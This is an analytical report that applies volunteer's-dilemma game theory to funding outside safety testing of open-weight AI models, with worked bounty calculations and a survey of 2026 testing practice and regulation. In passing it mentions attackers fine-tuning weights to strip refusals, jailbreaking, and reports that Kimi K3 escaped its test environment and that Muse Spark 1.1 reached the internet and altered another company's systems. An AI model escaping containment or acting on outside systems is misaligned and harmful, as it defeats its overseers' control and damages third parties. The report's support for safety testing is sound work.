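# Pooled bounties for volunteer safety testing of open-weight AI models

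## Open safety testing as a volunteer's dilemma

A pooled bounty is a fixed sum of money that a funder promises to split equally among everyone who does a certain job. Here the job is safety testing an open-weight AI model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone can test such a model but nobody in particular has to, so the question is whether one shared reward can get enough people to do it. No known study has tried the whole arrangement on AI models. There is, however, game theory about groups that need volunteers, along with laboratory experiments in which people play such games and the record of related schemes such as payments for finding software bugs.

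### Open weights and what outside testers do

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. *Beyond the binary*, a 2026 report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send the model requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for abuse, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model.

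A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used, because every copy works without the developer. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could retrain these two open-weight models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch". MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a government could still order hosting platforms and cloud companies to stop serving a dangerous model. That would make the model harder to get, but it would not affect copies already on private machines.

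Here, a tester is anyone outside the developer who examines a model, and a volunteer is a tester who chooses to do so without a contract. Some testers read the developer's documentation and check whether the evidence supports its claims. Others run evaluations, which are standard, scored sets of tasks or questions. Others do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that red-teaming and investigations of real failures reveal many high-impact risks that fixed benchmarks can miss.

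Safety testing of open-weight models also has to cover modified versions, which is mostly unnecessary for closed models, because the model that does harm may be a modified one. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned its own gpt-oss-120b (trained it further on chosen data) to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. A volunteer can try the same thing without permission, though not with OpenAI's training equipment. The US agency NTIA, in its 2024 report on open models, counted this kind of access among their benefits because it lets people with few resources take part in AI research.

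### Who tests these models in late 2026

Closed developers can choose their outside testers and put them under contract, so someone is responsible for the testing. For example, an independent vendor called Irregular did cybersecurity testing on Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. MacCarthy recounts that a misconfiguration by Irregular nevertheless let the model onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems.

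Outside testing is less consistent for open-weight models. The French company Mistral put its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on public preview on 6 October 2026 and announced that, until it released the weights, it would red-team the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". The weights followed on 29 October, the date of Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Outsiders chosen by Mistral therefore tested the model for about three weeks. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks and released an improved version, so any test result from early October needs rechecking on the final weights. In Mistral's own tests, the released model refused malicious hacking requests 96.6% of the time on average across three public sets of prompts. That figure applies to the model as shipped, before anyone has tampered with it.

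The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the lab removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. A safety-minded user would want someone else to reproduce these results and then test how much of the missing skill a little fine-tuning restores. That work is left to whoever downloads the model and chooses to do it.

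Some outsiders already test open-weight models for dangers. Cybersecurity researchers reported in the summer of 2026 that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones, and Hedlin also points to an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by the institute's American counterpart. In early December a new independent tracker compared how leading models behave as autonomous agents, and open-weight models did worst, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). But each of these testers chose its own models and questions, and developers keep releasing new models. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, its benchmark table listed eight open-weight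 models, including Ergo. The table also marks which scores came from independently run leaderboards, so outsiders already routinely measure how useful these models are for coding and office work. Nothing similar guarantees that outsiders have checked each of the eight for a given list of dangers.

The software industry pays outsiders through bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for reports of flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, distinguish these from plain disclosure policies, which may offer recognition and some legal protection but no cash. They reviewed the policies of 264 companies selling AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They counted jailbreaking (talking a model out of its refusals) as in scope in just 27% of cases, compared with 90% for model extraction (copying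 a model by querying it). These priorities suit open-weight models poorly, because extraction is no threat to a company that gives the weights away, while jailbreaks and harmful output are much of what a safety tester would look for. Bug bounties also pay only for flaws, so a tester who spends a week checking a model thoroughly and finds nothing wrong earns nothing, even though that result would be valuable to the model's users.

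### Does any rule set a minimum?

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Releasing the weights under a free licence does not exempt a model, but in-house testing can satisfy the Act. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for evaluators and found none. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This in effect sets a minimum number of risk areas, but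 neither the Act nor the code sets a number of outside testers.

American rules require less. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. In 2026 the federal government started a voluntary review of new models before their release, but MacCarthy writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standards.

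None of these rules gives a number that a bounty could simply adopt, so the funder or the community has to choose the required minimum. The unit matters as much as the number. Five testers who all try the same jailbreaks would meet a minimum of five testers but leave most of the EU's four risk areas untested. A minimum number of hours rewards slow work. A minimum number of risk areas fits the purpose best, but then someone has to decide when an area has been tested enough.

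### Diekmann's game

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, in which a group needs one person to do something burdensome. Everyone benefits if at least one person does it, including those who did nothing, and everyone suffers if nobody does. The usual example is a crowd of witnesses to an accident. Each would phone for help if sure that no one else had, but would rather someone else made the call.

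Write *c* for the cost of volunteering and *a* for what each person loses if nobody volunteers, with *a* larger than *c*. Everyone decides at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. One person's payoffs are then:

| | Nobody else volunteers | At least one other volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| This person volunteers | −*c* | −*c* |
| This person does not | −*a* | 0 |

No choice is best whatever the others do. If no one else volunteers (left column), volunteering is better, because losing *c* is better than losing *a*. If someone else volunteers (right column), it is better not to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where refusing to cooperate is best whatever the other player does.

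One volunteer is rarely enough to test an AI model, so the version that matters here needs *k* of them, out of a group of *N*. The benefit appears only when the number of volunteers reaches the threshold *k*, and extra volunteers add nothing:

| | Fewer than *k*−1 others volunteer | Exactly *k*−1 others volunteer | *k* or more others volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person volunteers | −*a* − *c* | −*c* | −*c* |
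| This person does not | −*a* | −*a* | 0 |

For any *k* above one, a volunteer in the left-hand column can bear the cost and still suffer the loss. Volunteering leaves a person better off only in the middle column, where one more volunteer decides the outcome. The next section examines how often people are in that position and what happens to the group when they rarely are.

The pooled bounty adds one term to the upper row. A funder sets aside a fixed sum δ and divides it equally among the volunteers, so each of *m* volunteers receives δ/*m*. In the simplest version, the funder pays whether or not the group reaches the threshold.

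### From the game to model testing

The translation is fairly direct:

| Symbol | In the game | In testing an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | People who could volunteer | People with the skill and the hardware to test this model |
| *k* | Volunteers needed | The required minimum of testing, counted in testers |
| *c* | Cost of volunteering | Working time, computing costs and the trouble of reporting |
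| *a* | Each person's loss if the group falls short | Each person's expected harm from relying on an under-tested model |
| δ | Shared pool | The bounty |

Some of these quantities depend heavily on the model. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, and gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Compressed to the same degree, the weights of a trillion-parameter model like Mistral Large 4 would take up over 500 gigabytes and need at least seven such processors. Kimi K3, with nearly three trillion parameters, would need about twenty. Testers can rent that hardware, but the rent adds to *c*. Reporting takes effort too. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields, and a tester whose finding affects several developers' models has to notify each one separately.

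The loss *a* is an expected loss, because falling short of the minimum makes a disaster more likely but not certain. If falling short raises a company's risk of a $600,000 incident by two percentage points, then *a* for that company is $12,000.

In an invented case with that figure, fifty companies and researchers use a model, and at least five of them must test it to prevent a loss of $12,000 each. A proper test costs $3,000 in time and computing, so the cost ratio *c/a* is 0.25, which is low and gives everyone a strong personal stake. The group would spend $15,000 to avoid losses of $600,000, but each member would like to be among the 45 who pay nothing. If four others are testing, a fifth tester spends $3,000 and saves $12,000. If only two others are testing, a third tester loses $15,000 instead of $12,000. A $10,000 pool split equally would pay $2,000 each to five testers, $500 each to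 twenty, or the full amount to a lone tester.

This is tidy, and it gets its tidiness from five assumptions. Later sections take up each of them.

1. All testers are equal. Everyone in the group has the same *c* and the same *a*, whether that person is a professional red-teamer or a student with a borrowed graphics card.

2. The benefit is all or nothing. Four testers out of a required five achieve exactly as much as none, and the sixth is a waste. Real testing presumably turns up flaws bit by bit.

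3. Failure costs the potential volunteers something personally. The game needs *a* to be larger than *c* for the very people who might do the work. Much of the harm from a badly tested model could fall on strangers who have never heard of it.

4. The funder can see effort. The pool goes to those who volunteered, so someone has to be able to tell a person who tested the model from a person who only filed a report claiming to have done so.

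5. Tests are interchangeable. The model counts volunteers and ignores what they did, so five people checking for help with bioweapons are worth the same as five people who split the risk areas between them.

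## Why a community can be stuck with no volunteers

Suppose for now that all five assumptions hold and that there is no bounty. Twenty companies and researchers use an open-weight model. A test costs $1,200, and if fewer than five users test the model, each of the twenty can expect to lose $12,000. So *N* is 20, *k* is 5 and the cost ratio *c/a* is 0.1. Five tests would cost $6,000 in total and prevent $240,000 in expected losses. Even so, the twenty can end up in a state where nobody tests and nobody has a reason to start.

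### When one more tester decides the outcome

A volunteer gives up *c* in every case and saves *a* only when exactly *k*−1 others volunteer. Volunteering is therefore worthwhile on average when *a* times the probability of that case is greater than *c*.

Game theorists call this chance the pivotal probability. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, trace the idea to the study of elections, where a pivotal voter is one whose vote changes the result. If each of the others volunteers with probability *x*, independently of the rest, the pivotal probability is

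C(N−1, k−1) · x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(N−k)

The first factor is the number of ways to pick *k*−1 people from the *N*−1 others, which is 3,876 for four out of nineteen. The second is the chance that everyone picked volunteers, and the third is the chance that none of the rest volunteer.

For the twenty users, testing is worth the cost only when the pivotal probability is above 10%. The formula gives these values:

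| Share who volunteer | Pivotal probability | Average gain from testing, after its cost | Chance that at least five test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003% | −$1,200 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 1.1% | −$1,065 | 0.3% |
| 11% | 10% | about 0 | 6% |
| 21% | 22% | +$1,435 | 42% |
| 34% | 10% | about 0 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.7% | −$1,110 | 99% |

Testing is a waste of money at both the lowest and highest volunteering rates in the table. When 1% of the community volunteers, a tester has about one chance in 30,000 of being the fifth, and when half volunteers, there are almost certainly five testers without this one.

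### How volunteering spreads or dies out

The table gives the incentive at each level of volunteering but not the level a community will reach. For that, Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, use replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology under which a behaviour spreads when it earns more than the alternative. Without a reward, the rule is

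rate of change of x = x · (1−x) · (a × pivotal probability − c)

The equation describes a very large population from which a new group of *N* is drawn at random for each round of the game. For testing, this could be a big community whose members come across one new model after another and, without having to calculate anything, notice who did better and sometimes copy them. The factor *x*(1−*x*) is there because members change only by copying someone who behaves differently, so change is slow when almost everyone behaves the same way.

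If the share of volunteers in the twenty-user example starts at 5%, volunteers do worse than the others, so some give up. That makes the remaining ones even less likely to be pivotal, and volunteering dies out. If the share starts at 15%, volunteers do better than the others, so their share grows to 34%, where the advantage disappears. Above 34%, there are too many testers and some drop out. The example therefore has two stable states, one with no volunteers and one with 34%, or about seven of the twenty users, with a tipping point between them at 11%.

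Chen and colleagues call the lower state a defection trap. It exists for every *k* of two or more, however cheap the testing, because the pivotal probability falls to zero as *x* does, while the cost stays the same. Cheaper testing lowers the tipping point only slightly. Cutting the cost of a test from $1,200 to $600 lowers it from 11% to 8% and raises the upper state from 34% to about 40%.

The smallest case, which can be solved by hand, is a three-person group that needs two volunteers, described in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011). The pivotal probability is 2*x*(1−*x*), and setting it equal to *c/a* gives *x* = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2*c/a*). With a cost ratio of 0.1, the tipping point is about 5% and the stable state about 95%. If *c/a* is above one half, there is no real solution, and only the state with no volunteers remains.

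Real communities are finite, so chance matters. Archetti and Scheuring note that pure imitation then eventually leads to either everybody volunteering or nobody volunteering. But the mixed state can last so long, even in fairly small populations, that they think this eventual outcome hardly matters in practice.

### The highest cost a group can bear

The pivotal probability has a single peak at *x* = (*k*−1)/(*N*−1), where the average number of other volunteers is exactly *k*−1. If *c/a* is greater than the probability at this peak, volunteering doesn't pay at any value of *x*, and no state with volunteers survives. For the twenty users, the peak probability is about 0.22, at *x* = 21%, so testing collapses if a test costs more than about $2,600.

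The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, (*k*−1)/(*N*−1), as the critical cost ratio. The correct value is the peak's height, which their appendix uses, as do Archetti and Scheuring. In the twenty-user example the error would go unnoticed, because the position is 0.21 and the height is 0.22. But if the same group needs ten testers instead of five, the peak is at 0.47 and its height is only about 0.18. Anyone using 0.47 would expect people to volunteer for a test that costs $5,000, but volunteers disappear once the cost exceeds about $2,200.

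Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, prove that for a fixed *k* the height falls as the group grows, towards a limit above zero. The limit is about 0.20 when the group needs five volunteers, 0.13 when it needs ten and 0.06 when it needs fifty. So in a large group that needs five volunteers, each must stand to lose at least five times what a test costs, and in one that needs fifty, about eighteen times. A company that has built a product on the model might have that much at stake, but a graduate student who finds the model interesting probably doesn't.

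The fifty users in the previous section don't meet this condition, even though their cost ratio of 0.25 looked like a strong personal stake. For *N*=50 and *k*=5, the peak is only about 0.204, so their only stable level of volunteering is zero. The cost of a test would have to fall from $3,000 to below about $2,450 for another stable level to be possible.

The group does worse even before the cost reaches the limit. If a test costs the twenty users $2,400, a stable state with volunteers still exists, but only 25% volunteer and the group reaches its minimum about 60% of the time, down from 87%. If the cost rises slightly more, volunteering collapses, and lowering the cost again won't reverse the collapse. Suppose the price of renting graphics processors rises, testing dies out, and a year later the price returns to its old level. The community is then below the tipping point and stays there.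 Archetti and Scheuring describe this one-way effect, which physicists call hysteresis, in the three-person game.

### When the first tester already helps

In Diekmann's original game, one volunteer is enough, so a community cannot get stuck with none. If nobody else volunteers, a person who does is certain to make the difference. The state with no volunteers is therefore unstable, and the only stable state is *x* = 1 − (*c/a*)^(1/(*N*−1)). With twenty people and *c/a* = 0.1, each person volunteers with a probability of about 11%, and at least one volunteers 91% of the time.

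This outcome is poor too. People do equally well whether or not they volunteer, so everyone's average loss is *c*, the same as if they had done the job. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, noted how little people gain in this equilibrium and linked the game to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each bystander does less because others are present. Still, a community can get started without help if it needs only one tester, but not if it needs two.

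The sharpness of the threshold also matters. Archetti and Scheuring replaced the all-or-nothing step with an S-shaped curve, along which the benefit rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The stable state and the tipping point hardly moved unless the curve was close to a straight line. On a straight line, every volunteer adds the same small amount. If that amount is worth less to the volunteer than *c*, the situation is a many-person prisoner's dilemma and nobody volunteers.

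Diminishing returns change the result more. If the first tester gains more than *c* from the work and the last would gain less, the theory in Archetti and Scheuring's review gives a single stable state with some volunteers, so the community does not get stuck at zero. This might be true of open-weight models, since a first afternoon of red-teaming may well find the most obvious jailbreaks, which a company about to use the model would want to know about anyway. But people stop volunteering once another test is not worth the trouble to the person who would run it, and that could happen before the required minimum is reached. The community would find the obvious flaws but might leave whole risk areas untested.

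### Players who can coordinate

So far everyone has acted alone and with the same probability. The twenty users can do much better if they can agree on who does the work. Suppose they name five testers. Each of the five is now certain to be pivotal, and quitting would save $1,200 but cost $12,000. The other fifteen have no reason to join, because a sixth test adds nothing. No one gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) showed in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* that having exactly the required number contribute is always an equilibrium. This requires only that *c* be smaller than *a*, so it would work for the fifty users too.

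In the twenty-user example, the average user loses $300 with five named testers, about $2,000 in the 34% state, and $12,000 in the empty state. The loss in the 34% state comes mostly from times when too few people test, and partly from times when too many do.

The trap is therefore partly a failure to coordinate. Players can be rational, and know that everyone else is too, and still be stuck, because if the other nineteen do nothing, each player's best choice is to do nothing as well. There are also 15,504 ways to choose five volunteers from twenty users, and every user prefers a group that leaves them out. A small circle of firms whose security teams know each other could settle this in a meeting. Strangers who download a model from a public website have no obvious way to do so, so the version with a common probability *x* seems to describe them better.

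A community would probably struggle to reach a working arrangement by accident, or to keep one. The economists Myatt and Wallace (2003) studied games of this kind in which players revise their choices from time to time and sometimes make mistakes. In the example, if nobody is testing, four people would have to test at a loss at the same time before a fifth found it worthwhile. Once exactly five are testing, a single dropout puts the arrangement at risk, because any of the remaining four who reconsiders before a replacement turns up will want to quit as well.

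Myatt and Wallace also found that the presence of someone with very high costs can make an otherwise successful team fail, even though that person would never be part of a successful team. In *The evolution of collective action*, a related working paper in which players differ in costs and benefits, successful teams consist of either the most efficient contributors or those with the most unusual preferences. The main example treats all testers as equal, which hides both effects. The second result may be good news for model testing, since some people are unusually enthusiastic about breaking AI systems.

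### What theory predicts for larger groups

One might expect a popular model to be safer from the trap, because more people could test it. In the unrewarded game more people don't help. Nöldeke and Peña prove that when *k* stays fixed and the group grows, the best state that players can reach without agreeing on roles gets worse in three ways: each person volunteers less often, the group is less likely to reach its minimum, and everyone's expected payoff falls. With five testers needed and a cost ratio of 0.1, the numbers are:

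| Group size | Tipping point | Stable state with volunteers | Chance of reaching the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% (2.3 people) | 67% (6.7 people) | 93% |
| 20 | 11% (2.2 people) | 34% (6.8 people) | 87% |
| 100 | 2.1% (2.1 people) | 6.8% (6.8 people) | 82% |
| Very large | about 2.1 people | about 6.8 people | 81% |

Going from ten potential testers to a hundred makes each one far less likely to volunteer, but it barely changes how many volunteers a community needs or ends up with. Whatever its size, a community needs an average of a little over two volunteers to get started, and it then settles at just under seven. So when the burden of testing is small relative to the loss, the harm from a large group is real but modest.

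When testing is more expensive, group size can determine whether a community sustains any volunteers. If five testers are needed and the cost ratio is 0.25, as it is for the fifty users, a group of eleven can barely sustain volunteers and a group of twelve cannot. Nöldeke and Peña give a similar example in which six volunteers are needed, the cost ratio is 0.2, and the critical size is 22.

These results assume that the required number of volunteers stays the same as the group grows. If a rule instead required a quarter of a model's users to test it, going from 20 users to 200 would raise *k* from 5 to 50, and the highest cost ratio at which volunteering could persist would drop from 0.22 to under 0.07. Peña and colleagues analysed a stricter version, in which the group succeeds only if no more than a fixed number of people fail to volunteer. As the group grows, the stable state moves towards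 everyone volunteering, but the tipping point also rises, so a very large group reaches that state only if nearly everyone volunteers from the start. A minimum for testing would therefore work better as a fixed number of testers than as a share of users.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) describes the same two predictions (less volunteering per person and a lower chance that anyone volunteers) as fairly robust to changes in the set-up of the game with one volunteer. The paper's own model is an exception. In that model, people choose how hard to look for a fact, the search may fail, and anyone who succeeds tells their contacts. Having more contacts makes each person search less. People still end up better informed about facts that usually turn up after a little effort, because the extra searchers more than make up for the reduced effort, but they end up worse informed about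 facts that take a lot of effort. If flaws in AI models behave the same way, a larger community would become better at finding easy jailbreaks and worse at finding failures that take weeks to uncover.

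## What a shared reward changes, and how large it must be

When none of the twenty users is testing, the first one to start gives up $1,200 and cannot be the fifth tester. Money can break this deadlock only if it reaches that first person. A pooled bounty works well here because it pays each tester the most when the fewest take part. Chen and colleagues worked out how a pool of size δ changes a volunteer's dilemma with a threshold, in the simple version where the funder pays even if the group falls short.

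### The extra term

People decide before they know the turnout, so what counts is a volunteer's average share of the pool. The funder pays out δ unless nobody volunteers, which makes the average total payout δ(1−(1−x)^N). An average of *Nx* people share it, so each volunteer can expect

δ · (1 − (1−x)^N) / (Nx)

The gain from volunteering then becomes

a × pivotal probability − c + δ · (1 − (1−x)^N) / (Nx)

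and volunteering spreads wherever this is positive.

The payment is close to δ when hardly anyone volunteers and falls to δ/*N* when everyone does. The pivotal probability is zero when no one volunteers and, for the twenty users, peaks when 21% do. A community with a small bounty gets stuck at around 5%, where a second or third tester would already reduce each share but a fifth is still unlikely.

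### Four pools for the twenty users

The example again has twenty users, five tests needed, $1,200 per test and $12,000 at stake for each user. Its results are new calculations from Chen and colleagues' formula and don't appear in the paper.

| Pool | Stable states (share who volunteer) | Tipping point | Chance that at least five test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% or 34% | 11% | 0 or 87% |
| $1,200 (1.0*c*) | 0% or 35% | 8% | 0 or 89% |
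| $1,440 (1.2*c*) | 2% or 36% | 7% | 1 in 25,000 or 89% |
| $1,680 (1.4*c*) | 36% | none | 90% |

A pool of $1,200 or less leaves a community that has no volunteers without any, because the first tester would break even at best and would expect a loss if there were any chance of having to share the reward. The pool still lowers the tipping point, which would help a community that already had a few volunteers.

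When the pool is just above *c*, having no volunteers is no longer a stable state. With $1,440 on offer, a lone tester makes a profit of $240, so someone eventually tests. But two testers would get $720 each and lose $480 apiece, so volunteering levels off at about 2%. Two models out of three then get no tester, and for most of the others one person collects the whole pool. The funder spends an average of about $480 per model, and the chance that five people test any given model is about 1 in 25,000. Chen and colleagues are right that a small reward destabilises the state with no volunteers, but for a funder who needs five testers, the new state is almost as bad.

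The low state disappears once the pool passes about 1.38*c*, or $1,660. With $1,680, participation rises to 36%, or about seven of the twenty, and the community reaches its minimum 90% of the time. Each volunteer gets about $230 towards a $1,200 test, and their own stake in the result makes up the difference. The average user's expected loss falls from $12,000 to about $1,600.

A funder would be unwise to offer only $1,680. With that pool, testing is better than not testing by an average of just $12 when 5% of the community volunteers, compared with more than $1,800 when 20% volunteer. In the equation, any positive advantage is enough for volunteering to grow, but growth would be very slow around 5%, and real people would hardly notice a $12 difference. A pool of $2,000 raises the smallest advantage to about $210.

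### The cusp

Chen and colleagues' proof uses a curve showing the cost ratio at which volunteering would break even for each share of volunteers. That ratio is the pivotal probability divided by the fraction of the cost that the pool doesn't cover. If the pool is smaller than *c*, the curve is a single hump that starts and ends at zero. A horizontal line at the group's actual *c/a* either misses the hump or crosses it twice, at the tipping point and the stable state from the unrewarded game.

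If the pool is larger than *c*, the reward alone covers the cost of volunteering when few people volunteer. In that case, the curve falls from infinity to a low point, rises to a hump and falls again. The line crosses it once or three times, and three crossings mean there is a low stable state, a tipping point and a high stable state.

A larger pool lifts the dip. When the dip rises above *c/a*, the low state and the tipping point merge and vanish, leaving only the high state. A higher cost raises the *c/a* line. When the line rises above the hump, the high state vanishes, leaving only the low one. On a plot of the pool against the cost ratio, these two thresholds form boundaries that enclose the region with two stable states and meet at a point called a cusp. For five testers out of twenty, the cusp is at a cost ratio of about 0.45 and a pool of about 1.9*c*. With any larger pool, there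 is no trap at any cost ratio.

Chen and colleagues describe the cusp as a safe level of reward, and as more than most groups need. A funder who doesn't know how much the testers have at stake could use it to avoid having two stable states, but volunteering may still be low. With a pool of 1.9*c* and a cost ratio of 0.5, volunteering is about 10% in the single stable state, and the chance that at least five of the twenty users test is about 5%.

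The critical pool rises steeply with the number of testers needed. If the twenty users need ten testers instead of five, the critical pool rises from 1.4*c* to about 4.1*c*.

The paper measures pools by the reward ratio *p*, which is δ divided by *Nc*, the cost of having everyone volunteer. The critical pool for five testers, $1,680, is only 7% of that cost, which fits the paper's conclusion that the reward needed is relatively small. But the group needs only five of its twenty users to run a test, and $1,680 is 28% of the $6,000 that five tests cost. That is still a good price, though not as low as the paper's ratio suggests.

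### Larger groups, and rewards that can stop

Without a reward, larger groups do worse. Chen and colleagues found that with a shared reward, larger groups can have more volunteering, and a growing community can jump from low to high volunteering. Their calculation holds the reward ratio constant, so the pool grows in proportion to the group.

Suppose a funder promises $72 for every member of the testing community. With twenty members, the pool is $1,440 and 2% of them volunteer. If ten more people join, the pool rises to $2,160, which is above the critical level, and volunteering climbs to about 25%. If ten people then leave, the pool returns to $1,440, but volunteering settles at 36% rather than 2%, because the high-volunteering state still exists and the community is already near it. The paper describes this hysteresis, in which a community reaches its highest rate of volunteering by growing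 and then shrinking. Although the rate rises from 25% to 36%, the number of volunteers stays at about seven.

Chen, Gross and Dieckmann wrote in *Shared Rewarding Favors Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, a poster on the same work, that this effect could perhaps become a practical recommendation for social planners. But recruiting a crowd and then dismissing it seems a roundabout way to use the effect, when a funder could temporarily offer a larger pool instead.

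In the strong-stake example, the funder could stop paying once volunteering among the twenty users reaches 36%. It would then fall only to 34%, which is stable without any reward, so the bounty would be a one-off cost of getting a community started. This works only if the same people, or people who copy them, go on to test one model after another, and if chance never takes the share below 11%. It also depends on the stake, because for the fifty users from the first section, with a cost ratio of 0.25, no level of volunteering above zero is stable unless someone keeps paying.

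If the pool is a fixed amount of money, a larger community does not help. A pool of 1.4*c* still removes the trap in a very large community that needs five testers, but the chance of reaching five is about 85%, slightly lower than with twenty users. The paper also reports that the critical reward ratio rises with group size. This is true when the required number of testers is a fixed share of the group, with the ratio rising from about 7% for five testers out of twenty to 9% for ten out of forty. When the requirement stays at five, the ratio falls to about 1.4% for a group of a hundred.

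### When testers have little at stake

These results all depend on a loss of $12,000 for each user who might do the testing. Suppose the loss is only $2,400, so that the cost ratio is 0.5. With a pool of $1,680, fewer than one of the twenty people now volunteers on average (3.8%), and the chance that at least five test is about 1 in 1,300. This is the only stable state, so there is no better one for the group to move to. To get at least five testers 90% of the time, the funder needs a pool of about 6*c*, or roughly $7,300. Hiring five testers at cost would take $6,000.

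If people lose nothing personally when testing falls short, the pool is their only reason to volunteer. They join until the average payment falls to the cost of a test, which happens at about δ/*c* volunteers. A pool worth five tests therefore attracts about five people and roughly covers their costs. Chen and colleagues find the same result in large groups, where the share of volunteers approaches *p*, which amounts to δ/*c* people.

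A shared reward is an inefficient way to pay for tests because nobody decides who takes part. If each of twenty people volunteers with a probability of 25%, the average turnout is five, but at least five turn up only 59% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes an average turnout of about 7.2. If the testers had no personal stake, the funder would have to pay for all 7.2 tests, 2.2 more than if someone coordinated the testers. At a cost ratio of 0.5, the testers' own stake covers the cost of a little over one of the 7.2.

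For five testers out of twenty, the required pool grows with the cost ratio as follows:

| Cost ratio *c/a* | Pool that removes the trap | Chance of five testers with that pool | Pool for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3*c* | 95% | 1.3*c* |
| 0.1 | 1.4*c* | 90% | 1.4*c* |
| 0.2 | 1.5*c* | 76% | 4.3*c* |
| 0.5 | no trap above *c* | almost 0 just above *c* | 6.1*c* |
| No personal stake | no trap above *c* | almost 0 just above *c* | 7.2*c* |

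For bounty designers, the most important change is between cost ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.1, the pool that removes the trap also gets the community to its minimum nine times out of ten. At 0.2, a pool of about the same size still removes the trap, but the community misses its minimum about a quarter of the time, and fixing that nearly triples the cost. At cost ratios of about 0.26 and above, a 90% chance of getting five volunteers costs more than hiring five testers.

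The fifty users are close to that point. A pool of about $4,750 removes their trap but gives them only about a 60% chance of reaching five testers. The $10,000 pool from the first section would attract an average of 6.4 volunteers and raise that chance to 78%. A 90% chance would take a pool of about $17,000, which is more than the $15,000 it would cost to hire five testers at $3,000 each.

### A pool compared with hiring

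Hiring can be the better choice even when users have a large stake. For the twenty users with $12,000 each at risk, a $1,680 pool saves the funder more than $4,000 compared with hiring. But it leaves a 10% chance of falling short, an expected loss of $24,000 across the group, and it brings in about seven testers, whose work costs over $8,600. Together, the expected loss and the work come to about $33,000, compared with $6,000 for hiring five testers who do the job. A pool of this size therefore suits a funder with a small budget, but hiring is better if the funder counts the users' losses as its own.

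The model leaves out some advantages of a pool. It assumes that every tester has the same cost, but an open offer would tend to attract people who have low costs or enjoy testing, including people the funder has never heard of. A funder who hires must first find five competent testers and agree terms with each. The figure of 5*c* also assumes that professionals charge no more than a volunteer's costs.

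If the funder instead paid every volunteer a fixed fee, the fee would have to exceed $1,200 to persuade the first person to test. All twenty users would then find testing worthwhile, for a total cost of more than $24,000. Splitting a fixed sum avoids this, because each person's payment shrinks as more people join. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) studies a different way to limit the cost, in which an institution pays individual rewards only while the number of cooperators is below a set level. For model testing, the simplest version would be to offer five paid places, first come, first served. That costs about as much as hiring, and it also solves the coordination problem, because the sixth person knows not to start.

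### What a test costs and what a tester could lose

The result depends on *c/a*, which no known study has measured for people who test AI models. There is some evidence about *c*. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of which involved human testers. The exercises with human testers lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the incentives ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI told prospective members of its expert red-teaming network that they might be asked for as little as five to ten hours in a year.

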